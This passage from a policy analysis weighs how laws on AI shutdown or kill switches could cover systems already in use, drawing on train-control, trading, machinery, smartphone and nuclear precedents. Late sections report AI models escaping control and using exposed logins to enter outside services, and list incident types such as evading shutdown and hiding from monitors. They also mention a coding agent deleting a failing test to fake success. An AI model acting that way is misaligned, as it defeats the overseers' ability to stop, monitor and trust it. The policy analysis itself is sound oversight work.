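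The GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) found that 20 of 29 railways expected to finish installing PTC one to five years late. Freight and passenger companies warned Congress that they would probably have to close major routes without an extension, according to METRO Magazine's *GAO* (2015). Efforts to pass an extension had stalled after an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia too fast in May 2015, killing eight people. That crash was a strong argument against delay because PTC would have prevented it, but closing the routes would have stranded passengers and cut off supplies to factories. That autumn, Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018.

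A notice from the U.S. Department of Transportation sets out the conditions a railway had to meet to qualify for two more years. These included a schedule for finishing as soon as practicable and a written promise to comply by the end of that schedule. Most railways in the first group also had to be running tests in regular service on at least part of their track. GAO calculated that as many as two-thirds of the 29 commuter railways might not have left enough time to meet the 2018 deadline or qualify for the extension through those tests. About half of the 40 railways installing PTC were still fitting equipment in June 2018, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2018).

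The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that PTC was operating on all 57,536 miles of route that required it. The work had taken just over twelve years, compared with the seven that Congress first allowed.

### What train control cost and prevented

Before installation, the FRA estimated that PTC would cost about $13.2 billion, including maintenance, nearly 20 times its estimated safety benefits of about $674 million. GAO did not trust the precise figures, some of which rested on data up to ten years old, but agreed that costs would exceed benefits. Congress had already required PTC, and the law left the FRA little room to choose a cheaper way of preventing the same accidents.

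In 2013 the industry forecast costs of $8 billion for freight railways and at least $2 billion for commuter lines. The FRA's announcement of completion gives no final cost, but it lists about $3.4 billion in federal grants and loans. The freight railways' trade association later put spending by the largest companies at about $11.5 billion, 44 per cent above its forecast. That figure comes from firms with an interest in showing how much the mandate cost them, but an overrun is plausible after five extra years of work.

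The effect on safety is much harder to measure. Train accidents killed about ten people a year from 2003 to 2012, by the FRA's figures. The Los Angeles collision alone killed about 25, so a single crash can change the totals more than a new safety system does. PTC also cannot prevent the deaths at road crossings and among trespassers that made up 95 per cent of all rail-related deaths. The best evidence that it works still comes from investigating individual crashes, which can establish whether the system would have stopped the train.

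PTC may eventually save railways some money. It requires dispatching systems to locate a train to within a ten-thousandth of a mile, when most had worked to a tenth of a mile. One railway thought that combining PTC with its fuel-saving software might reduce fuel use by a further 1 to 2 per cent, though GAO found that such gains would need more investment. An AI retrofit might also save some money, because a firm that has listed its agents and their credentials can find the ones it is paying for but no longer needs.

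### Trading software: rules for programs already running

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to a market to maintain controls that block erroneous orders, and orders above a preset financial limit, before they reach the market. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Firms had about eight months, until 14 July 2011, to meet the first requirements, and until 30 November 2011 to meet certain others.

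*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue. A firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, since otherwise it could not cancel only part of its trading.

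Other articles cover stopping the algorithm itself, since cancelling its orders does not stop it. A firm must have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system without causing disorderly trading, and a plan for managing the positions that remain. An automatic limit must disable a system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. Monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must test once a year whether these controls can withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

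This describes a shutdown function much more completely than the EU AI Act or H.R. 9917 does. It covers detection, the authority to act and what happens after the stop, all of which caused problems in the AI cases of 2026.

The regulation applied from 3 January 2018 and made no exception for existing systems. The Commission adopted it in July 2016, giving firms nearly 18 months' notice. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm with several trading systems does not need one piece of software to control them all. It can combine switches with procedures suited to each system, as long as a single decision leads to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any chosen part of them. This is a sensible way to treat old software because it specifies the result and lets the firm decide how to connect the parts.

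*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders, for example when a technical fault prevents the member from doing so. The nearest equivalent for AI is a model provider that can refuse an agent's requests.

The cost of the kill function is hard to separate from that of MiFID II, the wider financial-markets law, which also covers investor protection, market transparency and much else. The UK government cites a Commission estimate for the whole law of €512 million to €732 million in one-off costs across Europe, and €312 million to €586 million a year after that. Its own best estimate was £263 million at the start and £121 million a year. In both estimates, the yearly cost is a large share of the initial cost, which fits the earlier point that staff and testing can cost more than the switch.

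### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of a trading program for about 45 minutes, which ultimately cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident.

The program was a router, which divided a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to different markets. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had used a counter to determine when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether the old function still worked.

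In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not require anyone else to check the work. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old function, so when orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old function started again. Without the counter, it did not stop when an order was complete. It sent millions of orders in response to 212 customer orders, resulting in 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

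Knight had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as trading began. The account that held the positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its main monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy.

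Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and the router kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which caused the old function to start on those servers too. H.R. 9917 lists returning to an earlier version as one of its fallbacks, but at Knight this made the problem worse because the earlier version contained the fault.

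Spread evenly, the loss came to about $10.2 million a minute, so a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. This is a rough illustration, since the loss also depended on how share prices moved and how Knight later sold its positions. When the router stopped, the firm held about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell.

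The EU's kill function alone probably would not have helped Knight much, because most of the orders turned into trades too quickly to cancel. An automatic limit on repeated executions would have helped much more, as would a check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The permanent limit on orders in the purchasing example would play the same role for an AI agent as the limit on executions.

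The SEC's rule had been in force for more than a year when it failed at Knight. Before the compliance date, Knight's staff had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm complied. They had not asked what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight added one important trading desk to its written description of controls only in July 2012, nearly a year late, although the desk had already caused erroneous trades. Its chief executive had already signed the annual certificate in March.

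A developer could easily meet an AI shutdown mandate in the same way, by recording its existing off-switches and never testing the system that has none. Knight had an automatic shutdown, but only for some strategies of one trading group. It paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, less than 3 per cent of what the fault had cost it.

No one has reliably measured how many losses the American and European rules have prevented, but an error in May 2022 gives some idea of how the controls perform. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order worth $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to an algorithm that was to sell the shares over the day. The trader's cancellation stopped the algorithm after it had sold $1.4 billion,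 but the automatic controls should have blocked far more of the order before it reached the algorithm.

### Old machines in the workplace

European law instead made employers responsible for factory machinery already in use. Directive 89/655/EEC, adopted in November 1989, required work equipment to have a control that stopped it completely and safely. The stop control had to take priority over the start control. Equipment also needed an emergency stop where its hazards and normal stopping time made one appropriate.

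Employers had to apply these requirements to equipment first provided to workers after the end of 1992. For older equipment, they had until the end of 1996. When the EU later added rules for mobile and lifting equipment, it again allowed four extra years for equipment already in use. Directive 2009/104/EC now contains the combined rules.

Under an annex to the directive, old machines did not necessarily need the measures that EU law requires of new ones. An employer could therefore add a stop button, and perhaps a brake, to a thirty-year-old lathe without rebuilding it to the current design standard. A similar rule for AI might require an old agent to have a gateway, but not the ability to reverse half-finished tasks.

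Britain implemented the directive through its Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1992, whose stop-control requirements applied to older machines from 1 January 1997. The 1998 regulations that replaced them require a readily accessible control that brings the equipment "to a safe condition in a safe manner", and a complete stop where safety requires one. An emergency stop is required only if the hazard and the machine's stopping time justify it. The regulations therefore allow for cases where an abrupt halt is not the safest outcome, as do the stop categories described earlier.

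On some machines, adding only a stop button would have left much of the danger in place. A circular saw can keep spinning after the operator cuts the power, so it may also need a brake. Britain's Health and Safety Executive later set staggered dates for fitting brakes to different kinds of woodworking machine, which let workshops spread the cost. Similarly, an AI agent with jobs in a queue may keep running them after it receives a stop command.

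Little is known about what the old-machine rules cost or how many injuries they prevented. Workplace injuries have fallen in Britain since the 1990s, but manufacturing has also shrunk and employers have replaced many old machines, so the decline does not show how much stop controls helped. The rules are more useful as a legal model than as evidence of cost. They placed the duty on the organisation using the machine, which could comply even if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

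### Smartphones: a law for new devices only

California, by contrast, exempted existing phones from the law it passed in August 2014. S.B. 962 required smartphones made on or after 1 July 2015 and sold in the state to include a way for the owner to make a stolen phone unusable. The phone had to offer this function during initial set-up, the lock had to survive attempts to reset the phone, and the owner had to be able to reverse it. Retailers that knowingly sold a phone without the function faced a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

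The law also exempted models introduced before 2015 that their makers could not reasonably re-engineer, including those whose hardware or software could not accept an update. Manufacturers had less than a year to comply, but they did not have to change phones people already owned.

CTIA, the mobile industry's trade association, had opposed a mandatory kill switch. It warned that hackers could disable the phones of whole groups of users, including the police and the military, and that owners who recovered their phones might be unable to use them again. The law answered the second objection by requiring the lock to be reversible. The hacking concern was reasonable, and Nvidia later made a similar argument about chips, but no attack on that scale is known to have followed. In April 2014, before the law passed, CTIA announced that leading manufacturers and networks would voluntarily offer anti-theft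 tools on new phones from July 2015.

Apple had already done more than the law would require when it added a lock to the iPhone in September 2013 through a free software update, which reached phones people already owned. In June 2014 San Francisco's district attorney, New York's attorney general and London's mayor, who were campaigning for such locks, reported how phone thefts had changed between the six months before the update and the six months after. In San Francisco, robberies of iPhones fell by 38 per cent, while robberies of Samsung phones, which did not yet have an equivalent lock, rose by 12 per cent. In London, thefts of Apple devices fell by 24 per cent and thefts of Samsung devices rose by 3 per cent.

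This comparison is better than a before-and-after count, because a general fall in street crime should have affected both brands. It is still weak evidence, since the campaigners wanted the locks, Samsung's market share was changing, and some thieves may have switched from one brand to the other. It also doesn't measure the effect of the California law, which came into force nearly two years after Apple's update. Phone theft in London later rose again, helped by an overseas trade in stolen phones and parts, so the benefit of a lock may shrink as thieves adapt.

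### The four mandates side by side

| | Positive train control | Trading controls | Old workplace machines | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | Railway | Broker or investment firm | Employer | Manufacturer and retailer |
| Equipment already in use | Full retrofit | Same duty as new systems | Minimum requirements after a delay | Exempt |
| Time allowed | 7 years, later up to 12 | 8 to 12 months (US); nearly 18 months (EU) | 7 years from adoption | 10 months |
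| Time taken | 12 years | Knight still not compliant after a year | No reliable record | On sale in some phones before the law |
| Forecast cost | $13.2 billion | No separate figure for the EU kill function | No reliable estimate | No reliable estimate |
| Actual cost | About $11.5 billion for large freight railways alone, by their own count | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Effect | Clear in single crashes, not in totals | Not measured | Not separable from other causes | Thefts fell, mostly before the law applied |

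How long a mandate took seems to have depended more on how many organisations had to act together than on how hard it was to stop one machine. Engineers had known for decades how to stop a train automatically, but the difficult part was making the equipment of about 40 railways work together on shared track. A phone maker could decide alone, and Apple reached its existing customers with one update.

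These precedents give lawmakers limited evidence about cost. Only the railway mandate has both a detailed forecast and a usable figure for actual spending, and the two differ in scope. The agency's $13.2 billion forecast included maintenance and every type of railway, so the lower figure beneath it in the table does not show that the work cost less than forecast.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

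The railway mandate depended on the regulator's ability to list locomotives. The FRA could announce 100 per cent completion because it knew which routes and which 41 railways the law covered. The provider of a hosted model can similarly list its servers. But nobody knows how many downloaded copies of open-weight models exist, so nobody could calculate what share had complied or confirm that the work was finished.

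AI agents are also easier to copy than machines. A firm can start a thousand new instances of an agent in minutes, and one employee can launch an agent that is missing from the firm's inventory. A railway that had equipped all its locomotives could not acquire another that quickly or by accident. But if the firm adds the stop function to the template it uses to start agents, every later copy has it at almost no extra cost, whereas each locomotive needs its own equipment.

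The cost of distribution differs just as much. Railways had to take locomotives out of service and send crews to thousands of trackside sites, whereas a developer can update a hosted model's servers without visiting a customer. Multiplying the cost of PTC per locomotive by the number of AI systems would therefore be meaningless. Apple's update is a better guide for any system that its maker can still update remotely.

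A retrofit can be incomplete even when the update is cheap to distribute. Knight had only eight servers to update and missed one. The firm needed a second person to check the installation, a test of the old code and a rule about when to disconnect. Most of that would have been staff work, and these costs remain for AI even when the update is free.

Deployers of AI agents depend on other firms much as the railways depended on one another. A deployer can stop its own agent alone, but needs its suppliers' help to block actions already queued in their systems. A law could reasonably set a short deadline for what one firm controls and a longer one for what needs common standards. Coordination was easier under the trading rules because brokers already sent their orders to a limited number of venues that regulators supervised.

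How long equipment stays in use also matters. California could exempt existing phones because most owners would replace them within a few years. Railways and factories keep their machines for decades, so a rule covering only new equipment would have left the old risk in place for a generation. AI systems also vary in how long they last. Developers replace their leading hosted models every few months, but a hospital may keep a scanner for ten years with the same model inside it, and a business may leave an agent unchanged for as long as it seems to work.

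## Legal texts and proposals: how lawmakers can treat systems already in use

Lawmakers who want a shutdown function in AI systems must decide whether, when and how the requirement applies to systems already in use. The part of a law that settles this is called the transition rule. California's kill-switch law for smartphones let people keep the phones they already owned, while European law gave factories until the end of 1996 to fit stop controls to old machines. A lenient rule can leave dangerous old systems unchanged for years, but a strict one can force a hospital to switch off software that its nurses rely on.

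### The transition rules

The U.S. House bill H.R. 9917 covers any system "developed utilizing" more than $100 million of computing power. It sets no cutoff date, so models trained before enactment would count. The only exemption is for those who offer a model solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue the binding rule "not later than 90 days" after enactment, but the bill does not say how soon companies must then comply. US administrative law normally requires at least 30 days between a rule's publication and its taking effect, or 60 for a major rule. If the Secretary used the full 90 days, companies would have four or five months from enactment, unless the rule gave them longer. The bill also allows 30 days to correct minor violations and technical defects, but that period starts when someone discovers the fault, so it does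 not work as a transition period.

California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required a developer to have the shutdown capability before it began training a covered model, so the requirement probably would not have applied to models that had already been trained.

The EU AI Act exempts older systems more explicitly. Under Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was in use before a cut-off date only if there are later "significant changes" in its design. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026, the day the high-risk rules were due to start. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus also tied the cut-off to the start of the high-risk rules. Under that wording, a listed system that first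 goes on sale in November 2027 would be exempt, although the original text would have covered it from its first day.

Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet their own duties, which do not include providing a stop button.

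It is hard to tell when a change becomes significant. A recital in the Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that term partly by comparison with the provider's original conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements. A system from before the cut-off may never have had that assessment, so there may be nothing to compare the change with.

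Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 35, which Perez reproduces, gives systems already in operation 12 months to comply (until 1 March 2027), or 18 months (until 1 September 2027) in healthcare, education and finance. In the meantime, the systems "may continue to operate" unless the responsible authority determines that they "pose risks of causing serious harm", in which case it can request that the operator suspend or terminate them.

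Vietnam's authority can use this power before an accident occurs. Perez found only two triggers in his forty instruments, this one and Korea's, that depend on risk and do not leave the judgment to the regulated firm. But Vietnam's power lasts only for the transition period. After that, the authority has to rely on Article 12, which applies once a serious incident has occurred, so an old system that is dangerous but has not yet harmed anyone may be easier to stop before the deadline than after it.

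Korea's Article 60 only recommends the shutdown function, so it has no transition rule. However, a firm that receives a shutdown request must comply "in the absence of good cause", which the law does not define. A firm without a working shutdown function could say that it is unable to comply. If that counts as good cause, a firm that ignored the recommendation is in a better position than one that followed it. Perez also doubts that the power to request a shutdown would work in an emergency, because the head of any central agency can use it and no institution exists to coordinate them.

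### The nuclear backfit rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally has to justify a change to an existing nuclear plant before requiring it. Its backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, defines a backfit as a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new or amended regulation or a new staff interpretation of one.

The version of the rule that the NRC adopted in 1988 sets two tests. The change must bring a "substantial increase in the overall protection" of the public, and that increase must justify the direct and indirect costs at the plant. The analysis must cover the change in accident risk, the cost of installing and maintaining the equipment, and the cost of shutting the plant during the work. It also covers whether the added complexity could reduce safety and whether the change makes sense for plants of different ages and designs.

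Three exceptions free the NRC from making this case:

- The change is necessary to bring the plant into compliance with its licence, existing rules or its own written commitments.
- The change is necessary to ensure adequate protection of the public.
- The NRC is defining or redefining what level of protection is adequate.

The NRC must document why an exception applies, but in an emergency it can act first and write the evaluation later. Cost can influence how a plant achieves adequate protection but cannot excuse it from doing so. The rule makes this distinction because a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version in 1987 that could have let the NRC weigh costs when deciding what protection was adequate. The same court upheld the revised rule in 1989. In March 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC relied on the adequate-protection exception to require reliable vents at American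 reactors with containment designs similar to those at Fukushima.

A presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to overhaul its regulations by November 2026, so the wording may change, but the structure is still a useful model. A legislature that adopted it would have to decide whether the ability to stop an AI system is part of adequate protection or an improvement on it. Every owner would have to provide that ability whatever the cost if it is part of adequate protection, but if it is an improvement, the regulator would have to show that it is worth the money for each type of system.

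That second task would be much harder for AI than for nuclear power. The NRC supervises fewer than a hundred operating reactors and has detailed estimates of how each could fail. An AI regulator would have incomplete incident reports, unchecked surveys, and no list of the systems in use. A strict backfit rule could therefore prevent nearly all retrofits, including worthwhile ones, for lack of data.

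### A hospital triage system under each rule

Suppose a private hospital bought a triage system in January 2025 and has never altered it. The software ranks emergency department patients by urgency when they arrive. It uses a small model on the hospital's own server, and the vendor is a medium-sized company. Nurses can overrule a ranking, but the hospital has no tested way to stop the software and continue without it. The table places the hospital in each jurisdiction in turn.

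| Rule | Must someone add a stop function? | Deadline | Can the state order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | No, the model is too small and the vendor earns too little | None | Not under this bill |
| EU AI Act, private hospital | Only if the design changes significantly | None | Probably not under the Act while the exemption lasts |
| EU AI Act, system intended for public authorities | Yes | 2 August 2030 | Probably not under the Act before then |
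| Vietnam | The system must comply with the law, which does not specify a stop function | 1 September 2027 | Yes, during the transition if it poses a risk of serious harm, and after a serious incident |
| Korea, Article 60 | No, the function is only recommended | None | Yes, to prevent imminent harm to life or body, absent good cause |
| A rule like the nuclear one | Only if the benefits justify the cost or an exception applies | Set by the regulator | Yes, if adequate protection requires it |

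The EU result is the most surprising, because the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The exemption frees the vendor from having to supply a stop button and the hospital from having to suspend the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. If the software also qualifies as a medical device, national authorities can still restrict or recall it under the EU's medical-device law, but that law has no general requirement for an AI stop button.

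The same software could have a 2030 deadline in a public hospital and none in a private one. The deadline may not apply even in the public hospital, because it covers systems "intended to be used by public authorities". A vendor that sells one product to every kind of hospital could argue that it intended the product for hospitals in general.

The results change if the triage software sends its questions to a large hosted model. H.R. 9917 would then require the model's developer to have a shutdown function, if the developer met the size tests. After an emergency order, the developer would have to notify users "to the extent practicable", but nobody would have to make sure the hospital could manage without the model. Under the EU rule, the hospital could lose its exemption without doing anything. If the developer retired the old model and the vendor connected the software to a new one, that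 might well count as a significant change.

### The triage system under a cost-benefit test

This example applies the nuclear test using invented numbers. Suppose the system has five years of use left and, each year, a 1 in 50 chance of a fault that would cause $1 million of harm to patients unless staff could stop the software promptly. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, or $100,000 over five years. A full retrofit costs $60,000 to install and $6,000 a year to maintain, and prevents all of this harm. A written procedure for disconnecting the software and triaging on paper, with regular drills, costs $5,000 a year and prevents 80 per cent of it.

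| Measure | Cost over five years | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Full retrofit alone | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Procedure and drills alone | $25,000 | $80,000 |
| Full retrofit added to the procedure | $90,000 | $20,000 |

The retrofit narrowly passes the cost test when compared with doing nothing. Once the hospital has the procedure, however, the retrofit fails because it would cost $90,000 to prevent another $20,000 of harm. Even if faults were twice as likely, that $20,000 would rise only to $40,000. A regulator using this test would require the procedure but not the retrofit.

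The result also depends on how long the hospital says it will keep the system. With two years left, the retrofit would cost $72,000 and prevent $40,000 of harm, so it would fail the cost-benefit test even without the procedure. A hospital could avoid a retrofit by promising to replace the system in two years and then making the same promise again. A regulator that accepts a short remaining life as a reason not to retrofit should make the retirement date binding.

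### How transition rules change behaviour

An exemption that lasts until the design changes gives owners a reason not to change it. Suppose the triage vendor discovers that its model underrates the urgency of strokes in younger patients. Retraining the model would help those patients but might bring the vendor and all its customers under the full Act. The vendor could instead warn nurses and leave the model unchanged.

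The US Clean Air Act created a similar incentive. It exempted many older coal plants from the standards for new plants until their owners made a major modification. This encouraged owners to keep the old plants running and to describe large repairs as routine maintenance. In November 1999 the federal government sued seven utilities, alleging that they had made major modifications without the required permits.

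The most perverse case for AI is that a vendor might lose its exemption by voluntarily adding a shutdown function. This would deter vendors more than the cost of a new approval, since they would also become subject to the Act's rules on data, documentation and risk management. Lawmakers could easily remove this deterrent by stating that adding a shutdown function, or fixing a security flaw, does not count as a significant change.

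A cut-off date also encourages firms to sell before it arrives. The Omnibus gave them 16 more months for listed systems and 24 for regulated products. According to a recital in the Commission's proposal, a maker that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off can keep selling units of the same type as long as the design doesn't change. A hospital could then buy a triage system in 2029 that has no stop button and is still exempt.

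The exemption will probably matter least for hosted models, since their developers change them every few months. Old programs that run on a customer's own equipment change far less often, so they can keep the exemption longest. They are also the hardest for a provider to stop remotely.

A deadline may lead a vendor to withdraw an old product because a retrofit would cost more than its remaining sales are worth, and a hospital may then have to buy a replacement in a hurry. Vietnam's 18-month period ends on the same day for every hospital, bank and school, so they may all need the same engineers in the summer of 2027. The American railways had a similar problem with their regulator, which would have needed years to review all their safety plans if the railways had submitted them at the same time.

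The short timetable in H.R. 9917 could lead developers to retire older models rather than add account-level controls to them. This may be good for safety, but a customer that has spent months testing its product with one of those models would have to start again.

### Duties scaled to risk, and deadlines by sector

If lawmakers scaled duties to risk, they could cover many old systems without requiring the same work for each. They should assess both the harm a system could do before someone stops it and the harm that stopping it could do. A chatbot that helps staff draft letters might need only an account that an administrator can suspend. The triage system would need a tested disconnection procedure and a fallback, and a delivery robot would also need a way to halt safely among pedestrians.

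H.R. 9917 would require the Secretary to consider a graduated response, which is part of this idea. But it selects systems by size, so it omits the triage software and probably the robot. The EU selects systems by use but exempts the old ones. Use is the better criterion for a law about existing systems, because vehicles and robots accounted for most of the technical gaps Perez found among agentic systems, and few size thresholds would cover them.

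Any such scale gives firms a reason to place their systems in a lower category. Perez observes that laws often let the regulated party decide whether it has reached the threshold for acting. A regulator could publish a list of uses in each category, as the EU does, and allow firms to argue for an exception. A list is less precise than judging each system separately, but a small firm can read it without hiring a lawyer.

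Setting deadlines by sector makes practical sense because a hospital has to validate a change before using it on patients, while a retailer can often update its software overnight. But the sectors that need the most time are also the ones where a fault can do the most harm. Vietnam combines a longer deadline with a power to suspend dangerous systems, which is better than a longer deadline alone. However, the power is useful only if the hospital can work without the system, and Vietnam's transition rule does not require it to prepare for that.

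Staged deadlines would help with this. A hospital could have three months to list its AI systems and write down how to disconnect each one, a year to test its fallback, and three years to install a built-in stop function where one is worthwhile. The early stages are cheap and do not require the vendor's help. The regulator would also learn from them how many old systems exist, which it needs to know to set a sensible final deadline.

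### Substitutes, retirement and public money

Some old systems cannot have a stop function added at a reasonable cost, because the vendor may have closed or the device may not accept updates. Lawmakers can allow a substitute safeguard for these systems, such as disconnecting them from other networks, requiring human approval before they act, or restricting them to less dangerous tasks.

Commercial products can provide some of these substitutes from outside the system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce-owned MuleSoft. It lets an operator stop a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Khan's tests of cancel commands are a good reason to want independent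 evidence. The product would be of little use for the triage system, which influences nurses by displaying a ranking and may have no credentials to revoke.

A temporary exception that allows a substitute could become permanent. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the owner to explain why a retrofit is impossible, test the substitute every year, and apply again after two or three years. Substitutes would work much like the rule for old factory machines, which required owners to meet a minimum standard but not to rebuild the machines.

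Forced retirement makes sense when neither a retrofit nor a substitute can reduce the risk enough. None of the laws and bills discussed here orders owners to scrap every system without a stop function, although a Vietnamese system that cannot comply by its deadline has little lawful alternative. A fixed retirement date would remove the incentive to keep a system unchanged indefinitely and would give vendors a market for replacements. It would also end the old system's benefits. If the triage software finds urgent cases that busy nurses miss, patients could die after it is switched off, and a regulator should compare that loss with the risk of keeping it. Retirement is also nearly impossible to enforce for models downloaded to private computers, whose owners may never hear of the order.

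Public funding could prevent some of this loss by paying for the retrofit or replacement. Congress helped to pay for train control on the railways. Korea's 2026 framework act already provides for funding research into how to implement emergency shutdown in AI, according to Perez. Research funding is probably the easiest to defend, because one tested design could serve many owners. Grants to individual owners are more expensive and reward those who waited. If 1,000 public hospitals each received the $60,000 installation cost in the invented example, the total would be $60 million. The same money might do more good paying for drills and paper procedures, which it would cover for 12 years at $5,000 per hospital per year.

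### Duties on cloud and hosting firms

Lawmakers could require hosting companies to be able to disconnect a customer's server on receiving a lawful order. This would cover many old systems without anyone having to modify them. If 5,000 old systems ran on servers rented from ten companies (invented numbers), the requirement would apply to ten companies and avoid 5,000 retrofits. It would also work for a hosted system whose maker has closed, as long as someone is still paying for the server.

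Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* says that closing data centres, or disconnecting users from them, would stop nearly all current AI because third parties host it. Systems on the customer's own premises are harder to stop because the command needs remote access to the device, which the user may have disabled. The "nearly all" estimate is reasonable for large commercial services but takes little account of open-weight copies on home and office computers. The article also reports that a member of the UK Parliament has proposed an amendment to address the danger of an AI system escaping human control.

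The most detailed proposal, by Perez, would allow the supervising agency to order compute providers, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to interrupt specified activity when this is necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. The order would have to identify the activity, give reasons, limit disruption to other users, and specify the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they are met. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary.

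He uses the Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading in November 2008, to explain why compulsion is needed. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. A participant later said that the coalition could not force its members to act, because they would have quit. An AI agent may depend on just as many firms, and some of them could lose money by cooperating.

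A host often cannot see what its customers are running. The same server may run a dangerous agent and a pharmacy's ordering system, and stopping it would stop both. Perez's requirement to identify the activity would help if the agency had that information, but in the first hours of an emergency the agency may have only an internet address. A host-level stop is therefore best as a backup for when the deployer cannot or will not act. It would not help with the triage system, because that runs in the hospital's basement.

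### The sponsors of H.R. 9917 and their allies

Lieu and Moran base their case on the change from "AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", a phrase from a statement by Congressman Ted Lieu quoted by Reason. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) points to the attack on Hugging Face. It says OpenAI's models went unchecked on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services. It adds that a person who did the same would have committed a felony.

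Perez lists the organisations that endorse the bill: the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network. At least one of them, ControlAI, has argued for going further. Its *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes that governments have their own kill switches, so that a regulator with evidence of an imminent emergency could "pull the plug" on several companies at once. It adds that a developer that notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act.

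The sponsors' main example may fall outside their bill, which weakens their case. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes structured testing, and the attack began in a test. Lieu and Moran could reply that agents attacking another company's servers are no longer in a test, whatever their developer intended. That reading is reasonable, but writing it into the bill would be safer than relying on a court to accept it.

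The bill's limits matter more for old systems. TechTarget expects the $500 million revenue threshold to restrict the bill mostly to major developers, whose hosted models are among the easiest systems to stop. Supporters can answer that these models are also the most capable of causing the kind of catastrophe the bill is meant to prevent. The bill would still do little for a hospital with an old triage system. TechTarget suggests that buyers negotiate intervention capabilities in their vendor contracts, which a hospital could do at its next licence renewal.

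### Thierer's objection to government control

Thierer thinks the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill quickly against a cyber intrusion, and much more likely to misuse it or cause unforeseen problems. He told Reason that a mandatory switch over any information or communications system is extremely dangerous if abused, and that heavy-handed regulation of content raises First Amendment concerns. Reason compares the bill to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because central control could threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

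The events of June 2026 support part of Thierer's argument, because the administration caused the withdrawal of two models without disclosing a specific finding. But they weaken his case against H.R. 9917, because the government did this without the bill. The bill would at least define an incident, require a proportionate order and let a company seek review in a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company worried about abuse might prefer those rules to an unpublished export directive, though Thierer could fairly respond that the bill would add a new power without removing the existing one.

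His objection applies mainly to the emergency power. Congress could require companies to maintain a shutdown function but let them decide when to use it, as Kennedy's bill would. This would avoid most of the risk of political abuse, but nobody could then force an unwilling company to stop a dangerous system.

### Klaassen and Frazier on unclear authority

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would order a stop, what the switch would shut off and when using it would be justified.

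H.R. 9917 answers the question of who would order a shutdown more clearly than the other two. The Secretary would give the order, acting through the director of CISA and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill does not define "shut down", so it is less clear what the switch would shut off.

The most troubling part is the definition of a covered incident, which determines when the requirements apply. One kind of incident requires at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage, but the other three have no minimum harm: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario". The last includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this would cover a nuisance such as a coding agent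 deleting a failing test to make a program appear correct.

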